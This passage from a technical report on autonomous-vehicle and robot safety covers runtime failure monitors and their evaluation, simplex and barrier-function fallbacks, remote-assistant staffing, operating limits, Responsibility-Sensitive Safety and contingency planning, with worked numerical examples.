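Liang and colleagues used the test routes to choose the thresholds in the table. They also fixed thresholds in advance and tested them on two new sets of routes, where the monitor flagged 50% to 72% of failures and raised false alarms on 2.7% to 6.4% of frames. The monitor therefore worked fairly well on new routes in the same simulator.

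In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) examined what such monitors rely on, using the driving model VAD on recorded drives. They counted a plan as a failure if it averaged more than two metres from the human driver's path, or if it would have caused a collision that the human avoided. Unusual camera features predicted these failures no better than chance (AUROC 0.500), and unusual features in the model's bird's-eye view did little better (0.526). VAD's bad plans were evidently not concentrated in scenes with unusual features. In a separate test on LaneSegNet, a network that draws lane maps, unusual bird's-eye features did help to predict errors (AUROC 0.729).

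A monitor trained on VAD's failures did much better, scoring 0.844 with the internal planning features. But one that used only the car's motion, the navigation command and the planned path scored 0.900, and adding the internal features did not improve it. Liang and colleagues compared their monitor mainly with hand-designed scores, so its advantage may come from training on failures rather than access to the model's internals.

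Ma and colleagues tested whether signals such as inconsistent successive commands and unusually large or small movements could reveal when a robot was failing. On unfamiliar tasks with the robot model π0, a detector trained on these signals alone had an AUROC of only 0.31 to 0.42, worse than guessing. This is probably because π0 often fails by repeating the same unsuccessful grasp, so its commands stay consistent. With another model, π0-FAST, which more often swings about wildly, the same signals gave an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.76.

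The researchers then marked when failure began in a small share of the training runs. Training on these labels raised the best AUROC to 0.91 for π0 and 0.86 for π0-FAST, but the best result for a third model, OpenVLA, was only 0.67. At the most accurate threshold, the average alarm came before the average start of failure, although many individual alarms could still have come late.

Podolinsky and colleagues scored monitors only on alarms raised no later than the start of failure, with perfect early detection scoring 100 and random alarms about 20. A monitor based on Mahalanobis distance scored 71 on familiar tasks and 16 on tasks that needed a new skill. VLA-TuG scored 68 and 39 on the same tasks. On a real robot facing an unfamiliar task, VLA-TuG scored 26. The test counts an alarm raised just as failure starts as early, so a monitor with a good score may still leave no time to act.

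### Why a high AUROC can hide a poor warning

AUROC averages over every threshold, including ones with far too many false alarms. Suppose the scores for ordinary and dangerous moments follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give an AUROC of 0.85. The monitor then catches 43% of the dangerous moments at a false-alarm rate of 5%, but only 5% of them at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Because hazards are rare, a car may need the lower rate to keep false alarms from outnumbering true ones.

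A monitor's AUROC may also improve in ways that don't help the car. For DriveTransformer, Liang and colleagues' monitor raised the AUROC from 0.715 to 0.833 but flagged no more failures and added only 0.07 seconds of warning. It flagged more of the moments before each failure, but the car needs only one alarm. For VAD, another older monitor flagged 74% of failures, slightly more than the new one, despite an AUROC of only 0.677.

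Many tests score a monitor once per run and ignore when its alarm sounds. If a robot drops a cup after five seconds and the alarm sounds after fifteen, the monitor has still correctly labelled the run a failure. Ma and colleagues found that ActProbe, an earlier monitor, had an AUROC of 0.70 when scored on whole runs of π0 on unfamiliar tasks, but 0.55 when scored moment by moment.

A monitor may also score well just by telling easy situations from hard ones. Advani and colleagues tested whether monitors could predict when VAD's planned direction would differ from the human driver's by more than 10 degrees. The best AUROC was 0.925, but using the navigation command alone gave 0.795, because these errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads. Among sharp turns, where a warning would matter most, every monitor was close to chance, so a warning would mostly indicate that the car was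 turning.

### Which claims can support a safety argument

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In their review of monitors for safety cases, Hodge and colleagues recommend setting measurable requirements, such as a detection rate at a stated false-alarm rate. They consider a low rate of missed detections more important than a high AUROC, but warn that too many false alarms slow the system down and make operators distrust it.

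Engineers could use tests to support a claim such as "the monitor detects stopped vehicles in fog at least three seconds before the car would reach them". If the monitor does so in all of 300 independent, representative tests, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on the miss rate, with 95% confidence. The claim applies only to stopped vehicles in that kind of fog, and engineers would need new evidence after retraining the network. Conformal calibration can support a separate claim about false alarms in familiar conditions.

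No test can support the claim that a monitor detects unfamiliar situations in general, because engineers have to choose the situations they test. Hodge and colleagues point out that failing 1% of the time can still lead to serious hazards, so high accuracy isn't enough either. They also criticise studies that treat "out of distribution" as if it meant "unsafe".

According to the review, ensembles are inadequate for most safety-critical monitoring during operation, but suitable for checks before release and for functions with low safety requirements. The review also found that few studies report how long a monitor takes to run, and even fewer report the longest it could take. A safety case should include this worst-case time, because an alarm that usually takes 10 milliseconds but occasionally takes a second could use up most of the warning time.

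Hodge and colleagues call for several kinds of monitoring, covering the sensors, the model and its outputs. A monitor built into the controller is efficient but can fail along with it. A separate monitor is more independent, though it can have the same gaps if it learns from the same data. The safety case also has to show how an alarm changes the whole vehicle's behaviour, since even a correct alarm reduces harm only if a safer action is still available.

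## Fallbacks: simpler controllers, stopping and asking a person

After an alarm, a car can hand control to simpler software, stop, or ask a person for help. Each option depends on conditions that may not hold in an unfamiliar situation.

### The simplex architecture

The usual way to hand control to simpler software is the *simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. It pairs a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify with a simple one that engineers have proved safe under stated assumptions, and a switch chooses between them. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the design to a driving instructor's car, with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

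*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the simple controller does not have to do everything the complex one does. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps military aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup controller performs a single manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull upwards.

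The switch has to act while the backup can still succeed. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state *admissible* if it meets all the safety limits, and *recoverable* if the backup, starting from there, can keep the system within those limits from then on. Suppose a car is approaching a stationary obstacle at speed *v*, and the backup brakes at a steady rate *b*. The state is admissible as long as the gap *d* is above zero, but it is recoverable only if

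*d* ≥ *v*²/(2*b*)

A car travelling at 17.9 m/s (40 mph) and braking at 6 m/s² needs 26.7 metres to stop. If it is 20 metres from an obstacle, it will hit the obstacle at 9 m/s (20 mph) even with full braking.

The switch needs an extra margin because it checks the state only at intervals. Suppose it checks ten times a second, and the complex controller could accelerate the car at 3 m/s² between checks. By the next check, the car would have covered 1.8 metres and would need 27.6 metres to stop, so the switch must hand over control once the gap is below 29.4 metres.

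In the traditional design, the backup keeps control permanently once it takes over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) added a way to return control to the neural network and to retrain it after it proposes an unsafe action. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removed the need to prove the backup safe in advance, because the system checks the backup's commands during operation. Engineers can therefore use a neural network as the backup too.

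### Limiting the controller gradually

A simplex switch replaces one controller with another. A *control barrier function* instead limits the learned controller more and more as danger approaches. Engineers choose a quantity *h* that is zero or more in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, and require that

*dh*/*dt* ≥ −*α*(*h*)

Here *α* is a function that is zero when *h* is zero and grows with *h*. Far from danger, *h* may fall quickly. As it nears zero, it must fall more slowly, and at zero it must not fall at all, so a system that starts safe stays safe.

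For the braking car, *h* can be the distance left over after a full stop, *d* − *v*²/(2*b*). If *u* is the car's acceleration, the gap shrinks at rate *v* and the speed changes at rate *u*, so *dh*/*dt* = −*v* − *vu*/*b*. With *α*(*h*) = *kh*, the condition becomes

*u* ≤ *b*(*kh*/*v* − 1)

The table gives the limit at 17.9 m/s, with *b* = 6 m/s² and *k* = 1 per second.

| Gap to obstacle | Distance left over, *h* | Highest permitted acceleration |
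|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 33.3 m | 5.2 m/s² |
| 44.6 m | 17.9 m | 0 |
| 35 m | 8.3 m | −3.2 m/s² |
| 26.7 m | 0 | −6 m/s² |

A filter passes on the learned controller's command if it is within the limit and otherwise sends the limit instead. The car starts to slow early and brakes fully only if it has no distance to spare.

The guarantee depends on *b*. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 40 metres to stop. At a gap of 35 metres, the filter still calculates 8.3 metres to spare and requires only moderate braking, although the car can no longer stop in time. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) notes that barrier functions need precise models and explicitly defined failure regions, which are not always available in open surroundings. For example, a filter designed to avoid only solid obstacles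 would let a car drive into deep water.

### Switching from forecasts to worst cases

SODA-MPC, a system by Contreras and colleagues, switches from learned pedestrian forecasts to worst-case avoidance. It uses model predictive control (MPC), which plans a short distance ahead, carries out the start of the plan and then plans again. The forecast is the average of predictions from ten small neural networks. When these predictions differ by more than a conformal threshold, the planner instead avoids everywhere the pedestrian could reach, called the *reachable set*. At an assumed top speed of 3 m/s, this set is a circle with a radius of 3 metres after one second and 9 metres after three, enough to cover an ordinary street.

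Contreras and colleagues ran each method in 20 simulations. In some, the pedestrian followed a recorded path across the road, and in others they behaved normally for 1.3 seconds and then ran at the car at top speed, as if staging an accident for insurance money. A car that used only the learned forecasts got past the pedestrian in 70% of ordinary crossings but collided when the pedestrian ran at it. A car that always assumed the worst never collided but consistently failed to reach its destination. SODA-MPC got past the pedestrian in 60% of ordinary crossings and had no collisions.

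With so few runs, the difference between 60% and 70% could easily be due to chance, and 20 runs without a collision are consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 14%. The comparison with the other two methods is more informative because it shows that switching can avoid most of the drawbacks of permanent caution.

False alarms may be a bigger problem on a busy street. The monitor caught 91.3% of the abnormal behaviour and raised false alarms on 4.4% of normal data. Contreras and colleagues then tested it, without driving a car, on a larger forecasting model, Trajectron++. They counted a pedestrian's path as flagged if the monitor raised an alarm at any moment along it. The monitor caught 91.7% of abnormal paths but also flagged 13.9% of normal ones. If such errors were independent, a car passing ten ordinary pedestrians would have a 78% chance of at least one false alarm. The researchers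 acknowledge that their fallback may be too conservative in crowded scenes.

### Keeping options open while a language model decides

Avoiding the worst case doesn't require understanding what is unusual about a scene. A language model may be able to work out that a burning roof is a bad place to land, but it can take seconds to answer. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes AESOP, a system designed to keep a drone safe during that delay.

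Many times a second, a small model compares the scene with the drone's earlier experience. If the scene is unusual, a larger language model judges whether it is dangerous and, if so, which recovery plan to use. Suppose the drone could land in a field on its left or a car park on its right. Turning towards the field at once might put the car park out of reach. AESOP therefore plans a path to each site and makes the paths identical for as long as the language model may need to answer. The drone follows the shared part, usually slowing down, and can still reach either site.

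In 500 simulated scenarios, a drone using AESOP always reached the site that the language model chose. A planner that ignored the model's delay reached it in 23% of cases, and one that looked for a recovery path only after detecting danger reached it in 15%. These figures don't measure whether the model chose the right site.

The simulation also assumed an answer within 1.5 seconds, but when the researchers timed real queries, GPT-4 took 18.9 seconds on average to reason step by step. Answering directly was faster, but in written scenarios about an air taxi it reduced the share of dangerous anomalies GPT-4 recognised from 89% to 65%. These models are now old, but AutoAgent0 still needed seconds for each recovery decision with the much newer Opus 5. A car that held 40 mph for 1.5 seconds while it waited would need an extra 27 metres of clear road to still be able to stop.

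FORTRESS, a system by Ganai and colleagues, does its slow reasoning before any alarm. During normal flight, one model marks possible landing places in the camera image, and another lists general dangers such as "near human" or "high temperature". These queries took about 4 to 16 seconds each. After an alarm, the drone only had to compare nearby objects with the list and plan a path. The comparison took about a hundredth of a second and the planning took 1.3 seconds.

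The comparison uses an embedding model, which turns phrases into lists of numbers as CLIP does. FORTRESS treats a place as unsafe if its description is unusually close to one of the dangers, so it can accept a ladder but avoid a person standing on one. Accuracy, averaged across safe and unsafe descriptions, depended heavily on the choice of embedding model. The best model for a walking robot in a room under construction scored 90% on that robot's data but 72% on invented boating scenes. Another scored 97% on the boating scenes and 73% on the robot's data. A company would have to choose between them before it knew what its robots would encounter.

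*Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar idea for a small harbour boat. The software draws numbered paths over clear water on a camera image. A vision-language model then picks a path to follow, or keeps the boat where it is, until an operator takes over. The test used 40 harbour scenes with a diver's flag, a person in the water, a fire or a warning sign. At least 11 people judged which actions were acceptable in each scene.

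The best model chose an acceptable action in 68% of scenes, compared with 50% for always taking the path furthest to the right and 45% for always holding position. With only 40 scenes, the uncertainty ranges overlap. Models described the scenes better than they chose paths, and the model that chose best took 16 seconds to answer. The researchers also ran the whole sequence five times on the water. In those runs, a person triggered the alarm, and a slower model took about 30 seconds to answer.

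### When the fallback fails with the main controller

A backup may rely on the same information that misled the main controller. SODA-MPC's reachable set starts from the pedestrian's detected position, so if the sensors miss the pedestrian, neither of its planners will avoid them. AESOP and FORTRESS give their models descriptions of detected objects, so the models may never account for a fire that the detector missed. In their earlier system-level paper, Sinha and colleagues argue that fallbacks may need redundant or alternative sources of information. They also warn that a fallback can create a new hazard, such as when a drone with limited sensing lands on a busy road.

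The alarm may also come too late. A proof that a backup is safe applies only to states from which the backup can recover, but an alarm about unfamiliar input can sound at any distance from an obstacle. If it sounds when the vehicle is 20 metres from an obstacle and travelling at 40 mph, even a verified braking controller will crash. The switch should therefore also check continuously whether the state is recoverable, even when the monitor finds nothing unusual. Hodge and colleagues describe such a design, which calculates the states a vehicle could reach over a short period and hands over control if any are unsafe.

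Retraining the main controller can also weaken the protection, as Terrosi and colleagues found with their simulated car. They tested five versions of the car's driving network in 2,400 scenarios each. The table compares the second and fifth versions, with results averaged over four traffic levels unless noted.

| | Second version | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.60 | 0.42 |
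| Share of crashes the monitor prevented, lightest traffic | 76% | 57% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.154 | 0.174 |

Engineers who assumed that the monitor still prevented the same share of crashes would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre for the fifth version, which was 39% too low. The monitor used lidar and the network did not, so using different sensors did not prevent the problem. The study did not count crashes caused by needless braking, which could have raised the crash rate of either version.

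A switch based on a recoverable set should in principle work with any version of the controller, because the calculation allows for any action the controller might take next. But the switch protects only against hazards that the engineers have modelled, and retraining can still change how often the car meets unmodelled ones.

Predefined fallbacks may not suit what has happened. *An Online Data-Driven Emergency-Response Method for Autonomous Agents in Unforeseen Situations* (Maguire, Ketz and colleagues, 2021) therefore describes software that devises a response during the emergency. The software tries an action, measures how it changes the error of an autoencoder, and chooses the next action accordingly. A falling error means that the camera view is becoming more familiar. In a driving simulation, the method found a way to avoid unfamiliar objects in under two seconds. However, a familiar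 view is not always safe, and a car at 40 mph covers 36 metres in two seconds.

### Choosing how to stop

Stopping is the most common fallback, but people judged it acceptable in fewer than half of the harbour scenes. A robot arm that only stops also often stays stuck, so the software described in *SafeLoop* (2026) stores safe positions during a task and returns the arm to one when it predicts a hazard. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) proposes a series of responses: a safe stop, a short reverse to the last state with a safe way forward, a search for a new plan, and a call to a human operator. It recommends reporting how often a robot uses each one alongside its collision rate, since a robot that is safe only because it constantly stops is not useful.

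A car in traffic can rarely reverse along its path, so to reach a minimal risk condition it usually has to choose among the following manoeuvres.

| Manoeuvre | What must still work | Main dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | Brakes and a rough idea of what is behind | A collision from behind, or a blocked road |
| Pull over | Steering, a clear view to the side, and free space | Hitting a cyclist, or a person close to the car |
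| Continue slowly to a safer place | Most of the driving system | Driving into the original hazard, or being hit by faster traffic |

The best fallback depends on what has gone wrong. A car with a burst tyre and working cameras can usually look for space to stop at the roadside. A car that can no longer see to its side may do better to brake in its lane, at least on a slow street. Cruise's car misjudged where it had been hit and pulled over, dragging the woman who was underneath it.

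How long a car is exposed to danger also matters. Suppose a car with a partial fault is 500 metres from a motorway exit. It would reach the exit in 45 seconds at 25 mph, but if it stopped in its lane, it might wait 20 minutes for a recovery crew. If the car is safe once it leaves the motorway, continuing is better as long as driving with the fault is less than about 27 times as dangerous per minute as standing in the lane. That is probably true for a weak headlight but might not be for a failed forward camera.

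### How many people a fleet needs

Cars in a fleet share their remote assistants, so the time one car waits for an answer depends on what the others are doing. The average number of assistants who are busy is

number of cars × requests per car per minute × minutes per request

If 1,000 cars each ask for help once every two hours and each request takes one minute, answering them keeps about 8 people busy on average. If each car asks every five minutes, it takes 200 people.

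A company needs more assistants than the average workload requires, because requests arrive irregularly. In a standard queueing model, where requests are independent and vary in length, a car would wait an average of 68 seconds with nine assistants and about three seconds with twelve. A few spare people are enough because independent requests tend to even out across a large fleet. The 1,000 cars would make about 500 requests an hour on average, and more than 570 in only about one hour out of a thousand.

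A power cut breaks the assumption of independence because it affects many cars at once. Suppose every car now asks for help after five minutes of driving, and the company still has twelve assistants. They can answer 12 requests a minute, but 200 arrive in the first minute. Within ten minutes, about 800 cars would be waiting. The queue would stop growing only when about 940 cars were waiting and 60 were moving, with an average wait of 78 minutes. The company could not learn this from years of records of ordinary days, when twelve assistants were enough. If the unfamiliar scenes also took three minutes each to judge instead of one, the company would need 600 assistants to keep up with cars that ask every five minutes.

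San Francisco's outage produced a surge of this kind, though Waymo has not published the staffing figures that would show how far demand exceeded capacity. Smith suggested that sorting and assigning requests poorly could lengthen delays beyond what a staff shortage would cause. In a first-come, first-served queue, for example, a car that blocks twenty others may wait behind cars that block none. Smith also raised two problems that extra staff would not solve. A power cut could bring down the wireless network, or the cars might reject every action the assistants suggested.

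Even ordinary demand for assistants is hard to forecast when a service is growing. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars keep encountering situations they have no set response for as the company expands to 15 American cities. Sharing assistants between cities would help during a power cut in one city, but not after a software release that made every car more hesitant on the same day.

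Research on ships suggests that each assistant can safely handle only a limited load. Christensen and colleagues cite one study in which operators performed worse when supervising three vessels than when supervising one, and another that found takeovers can last more than 20 seconds even in simple conditions. They know of no published demonstration that one person can reliably supervise several vessels in realistic conditions. Remote assistants for cars usually answer questions instead of steering, which should be quicker, but they too must understand an unfamiliar scene to answer correctly.

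A company is unlikely to keep 200 assistants on duty for a rare emergency. It can have cars leave the traffic lane while they wait in the queue for an assistant, so that a late answer delays the passengers without blocking the street. During a citywide failure, though, hundreds of cars would need kerb space at the same time.

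## Acting ahead: limits, defensive driving and contingency plans

Fallbacks start after something has gone wrong. A company can also lower the risk beforehand by keeping its cars out of conditions they handle badly, or by having them drive so that they can still respond to whatever happens next. These methods lead to slower or fewer trips, even on the many days when no hazard appears.

### Restricting where and when cars drive

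A company can mark streets as off limits in its cars' maps, suspend service when rain or wind passes a set level, and cap the cars' speed. Waymo used weather restrictions and map changes in its flood recall. Such rules take effect quickly and work even if the controller cannot recognise the hazard.

Suppose a fleet has ten serious incidents in 100 million miles, and six of them happen in heavy rain, which accounts for 5% of its driving. If the cars stay parked in heavy rain, four incidents remain in 95 million miles, so the incident rate falls by 58%. The company gives up 5% of its mileage, probably at times when many people want a ride. It also learns nothing more about driving in heavy rain, so its cars will still be in early deployment in those conditions when it lifts the restriction.

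If the other four incidents have four different causes, no single new rule will help much. Engineers have to define a boundary using conditions they can name in advance and someone can check, such as the street, the hour and the rainfall. If a burst water main floods an approved street on a dry afternoon, the car is still within that boundary. Listing permitted conditions instead of forbidden ones doesn't solve this, because an entry such as "this street, in daylight, when dry" still allows for anything else that might happen there. A rule against "anything unusual" would cover the flood, but the car would need a runtime monitor to apply it, and monitors miss some events and raise false alarms. Wolf argues that adding special cases can never complete a safety specification, because circumstances and technology keep changing.

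A speed cap does help with hazards that nobody has listed. Slowing from 40 to 30 mph reduces the energy of a collision by 44%. With a half-second delay before firm braking, the stopping distance also falls from 36 to 22 metres, whatever the obstacle is.

### Driving within the visible distance

A fixed cap can be too slow for an open road and too fast for a blind crest. A car can instead adjust its speed to how far it can see. If it sees *d* metres of clear road, responds after a delay *τ* and brakes at a rate *a*, the stopping-distance formula gives the highest speed *v* from which it can stop in time:

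*vτ* + *v*²/(2*a*) = *d*

Solving this quadratic equation for *v* gives

*v* = −*aτ* + √(*a*²*τ*² + 2*ad*)

With a delay of half a second and braking at 6 m/s², a car that can see 30 metres may drive at up to about 16 m/s, and one that can see 12 metres at up to about 9 m/s. The table also gives the limits for a wet road, where the car can brake at only 4 m/s².

| Visible distance | Dry road | Wet road |
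|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 31.8 m/s (71 mph) | 26.4 m/s (59 mph) |
| 50 m | 21.7 m/s (48 mph) | 18.1 m/s (40 mph) |
| 30 m | 16.2 m/s (36 mph) | 13.6 m/s (30 mph) |
| 12 m | 9.4 m/s (21 mph) | 8.0 m/s (18 mph) |
| 5 m | 5.3 m/s (12 mph) | 4.6 m/s (10 mph) |

The formula assumes the hidden obstacle is stationary, but on a single-track lane an oncoming car needs part of the visible distance to brake.

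The relevant distance is also the one at which the car would detect an obstacle, which may be much shorter than the road in view. A car may detect a lorry at 200 metres but a dark tyre on the road only at 30. Engineers can measure this distance for objects they have thought of, but an unfamiliar object may be harder to detect than any of them.

Hazards can also come from the side. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) describes three collisions in 2023 and 2024 in which a bus, a delivery truck or an SUV hid another road user from a Waymo car. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van may appear only 5 metres ahead, and a car that allowed for this beside every parked vehicle would have to drive at 12 mph or less.

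People don't drive that slowly, and they rely partly on steering wide. In *Modeling Preemptive Behaviors for Uncommon Hazardous Situations From Demonstrations* (Parashar, Cosgun and colleagues, 2018), 24 people drove past a parked van or truck in a simulator, and a pedestrian walked out from behind it 30% of the time. The drivers began to move away 36 to 40 metres before the parked vehicle on one-way roads, but only 13 to 16 metres before it when there was oncoming traffic. All but one of them hit the pedestrian at least once. Steering wide was not enough to prevent these collisions, even though the drivers had practised with pedestrians stepping out from behind vans. However, distances are harder to judge in a simulator.

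### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Driving slowly enough to stop within the visible distance allows for a stationary obstacle just out of sight. In heavy traffic, keeping enough room to stop for a stationary obstacle would require very large gaps. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye proposed in 2017, permits smaller gaps by assuming limits on what other drivers will do. Its rules cover following, cutting in, right of way, limited visibility and evasive action.

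For following, RSS assumes that the car in front may brake at up to *b*₂. The car behind may accelerate at up to *c* during its response time *τ*, and then brakes at *b*₁ or harder. If the follower's speed is *v*₁ and the leader's is *v*₂, the smallest safe gap is

*v*₁*τ* + *cτ*²/2 + (*v*₁ + *cτ*)²/(2*b*₁) − *v*₂²/(2*b*₂)

The first three terms are the follower's stopping distance in the worst case, and the last is the leader's. Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (45 mph), the response time is half a second, and the follower could accelerate at 3 m/s² and then brake at 6 m/s². If the leader can brake at 8 m/s², the gap must be 24 metres. The follower would need about 43 metres to stop for a stationary obstacle from the same speed.

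The inventors of RSS argue that no collisions would occur if every road user followed its rules. They promise only that a car following the rules will not *cause* a collision, since another driver can still hit it. Even this holds only if the car measures positions and speeds correctly and the chosen limits are right.

Those limits can fail in several ways. The leader may swerve around a broken-down truck instead of braking, as in Wolf's example. It may also hit the truck and stop almost at once, which no limit on braking allows for. The follower in the example above would then crash at about 34 mph. If the road is wet and the follower can brake at only 4 m/s², while a leader with better tyres can still brake at 8 m/s², the safe gap grows from 24 to 43 metres. A car that doesn't detect that the road is wet will follow too closely while still satisfying its own rule.

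Strict limits also have a drawback. Wolf cites a study of RSS on German motorways as an example of research that often classes ordinary human driving as unsafe, although such driving leads to few accidents. When a car keeps the full required gap among such drivers, others tend to move into the gap, and the car must drop back again each time.

### One first move, several continuations

If a car will soon know more, it can use contingency planning to reduce the drawbacks of caution. It plans a single first movement, then a separate branch for each way the scene might develop, much as the AESOP system keeps two landing sites within a drone's reach. In *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) class this as a proactive method.

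If development *s* has probability *p*ₛ, a typical planner minimises

*J*_shared + Σₛ *p*ₛ *J*ₛ

where *J*_shared is the cost of the common first part, such as lost time and discomfort, and *J*ₛ is the cost of the branch for *s*. Every branch must also avoid a collision. An unlikely development therefore has little influence on how fast or comfortable the plan is, but the car must still be able to respond to it safely.

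Suppose a car approaches the junction with the dark signals at 12 m/s (27 mph) and is 22 metres from the path of the van on the left. The van will probably stop, and in one second its movement will show whether it is stopping. The car can brake at up to 6 m/s².

| Car's plan | If the van stops | If the van drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Keep its speed for one second | No delay | The car can't stop and enters the van's path at 5 m/s |
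| Slow to 10 m/s over one second, then choose | 0.2 seconds lost | The car stops by braking at 4.5 m/s² |
| Commit to stopping in either case | 5 seconds lost | The car stops by braking at 3.3 m/s² |

The second plan avoids the van with almost no delay. A planner without branches could also recalculate after a second, which would cut its delay from 5 seconds to about 0.4. But it would still brake harder than necessary at first, because its calculation leaves out the information it is about to receive.

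The car can't delay its decision much longer than a second. At 10 m/s with 11 metres left, it needs 8.3 metres to stop even when braking as hard as it can, so it must decide within about another quarter of a second. If it's still unclear by then what the van will do, the car has to stop.

### Tests of contingency planners

*Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* (Bouzidi, Derajic and colleagues, 2025) compared planners in 100 simulated merges among three other vehicles. A learned network produced six forecasts for each vehicle. The researchers' own planner groups forecasts that leave the car similar room to drive, so two branches can cover many of them.

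| Planner | Merged | Gave up | Collided | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the likeliest forecast | 87% | 7% | 6% | 6.8 m/s |
| One plan that satisfies the four likeliest | 87% | 13% | 0% | 6.4 m/s |
| Four branches, one per forecast | 92% | 7% | 1% | 7.8 m/s |
| Two branches, each covering a group | 96% | 4% | 0% | 8.2 m/s |

Allowing for several forecasts in a single plan prevented the collisions but made the car give up nearly twice as often. When the plan had branches, the car was safer and faster than when it relied on the likeliest forecast. Even after a hundred merges without a collision, though, the true collision rate could be as high as 3%. The version with four branches also took 233 milliseconds to compute each plan, which is too slow for a controller that updates every 100 milliseconds.

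In a busier scene with 12 other road users, the planner that used only the most likely forecast crashed, and the one without branches got stuck at the entrance to the junction. The two-branch planner completed the turn. At one point it needed 1.7 seconds to predict the others' behavior with enough confidence, but its faster branch would have become impossible after 0.9 seconds, so it replaced that branch with a more cautious one that allowed enough time. When Bouzidi and colleagues removed the check that compares these two times, the car failed to cross safely.

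Contingency planning can also make driving within the visible distance smoother. Nyberg and colleagues simulated a car approaching a crest at about 15 m/s (34 mph), where its view shrinks from 50 metres to 15. It could brake at 5 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds, so by the sight-distance formula it should have slowed to 11 m/s (25 mph). They tested three versions:

- **Visible traffic only:** The car kept its speed and could not stop in time for a stationary vehicle behind the crest.
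- **With a safety filter:** The filter did nothing for two seconds and then braked hard, whether or not a vehicle was there. If the road was clear, the car accelerated sharply until the filter intervened again.
- **With contingency planning:** The car slowed early and gently, and could still stop for the hidden vehicle.

The third planner chooses the best movement as if nothing were hidden, but rejects any movement that would leave the car unable to stop if something were hidden. Its guarantee holds only if hidden vehicles stay within assumed limits on speed and acceleration and the car perfectly detects everything in view.

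*Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests a contingency planner at a simulated blind junction in dense traffic. The planner got the car through in 12.5 seconds, while two existing planners took 16.4 and 17.9 seconds and nearly stopped on the way. A version of the new planner that ignored hidden traffic crashed. The researchers also ran their planner on a one-tenth-scale robot car.

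Tests with full-size vehicles have been simpler. *A Vehicle System for Navigating Among Vulnerable Road Users Including Remote Operation* (2025) describes a prototype vehicle whose planner keeps fallback paths ready. On a closed track, the vehicle drove around fixed obstacles and a moving dummy cyclist. None of these results comes from public roads.

The branches also cover only developments that engineers or a forecasting network have supplied. If a van starts to roll backwards and none of the six forecasts includes this, the car has no branch for it. In their review, Zheng and colleagues call the events these planners handle "known unknowns", because designers know their form but not when they will happen. They find that methods for physical hazards often come with formal guarantees, while those for out-of-distribution events rely heavily on testing.

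### Staying in familiar states

Another approach is to keep the controller in situations that resemble its training data. Rejecting every action whose immediate result is unfamiliar is not enough, because a familiar step can lead to a situation where every way forward is unfamiliar. For example, a car's training data may cover a motorway slip road well but include almost nothing about the snow-covered motorway it leads to.

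A Lyapunov density model looks further ahead. Kang (2022), in *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift*, explains that it gives each action *a* in a state *s* a value *G*(*s*, *a*), which starts at −log *P*(*s*, *a*), where *P* is the density of the training data there. A high value means little data. The method then updates the values repeatedly:

*G*(*s*, *a*) ← max{−log *P*(*s*, *a*), min over *a*′ of *G*(*s*′, *a*′)}

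Here *s*′ is the state that follows, and the minimum corresponds to the best action *a*′ available there. So an action's value becomes the worst lack of data the controller will face later, even if it chooses the best actions from then on.

The densities in the table are invented. The controller may take only actions with a value of at most 2.3, which corresponds to a density of 0.1.

| Action | Density | Starting value | After one update | After two updates |
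|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn towards the slip road | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 4.6 |
| Drive up the slip road | 0.4 | 0.9 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Drive on the snowy motorway | 0.01 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Take the side street | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The simple rule permits the turn towards the slip road, and the car gets trapped. After two updates, the turn is forbidden, and the car takes the side street.

Kang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated hopping robot, a lunar lander and the control of blood glucose. It outperformed the simple density rule in several of these tasks, but the results depended heavily on the choice of limit. The hopping robot fell over when the limit allowed too much unfamiliarity and stood still when it allowed too little.

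The model learns from the same data as the controller, so it can also be wrong in unfamiliar states, which weakens its guarantee. On a road, what happens next also depends on other people and events. A car already in San Francisco's traffic could not have avoided the unfamiliar conditions of the power cut, whatever action it chose. Familiar behaviour can also be unsafe. If many of the recorded drivers followed too closely, the model will assign that behaviour a high density.

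### When caution leaves no acceptable move

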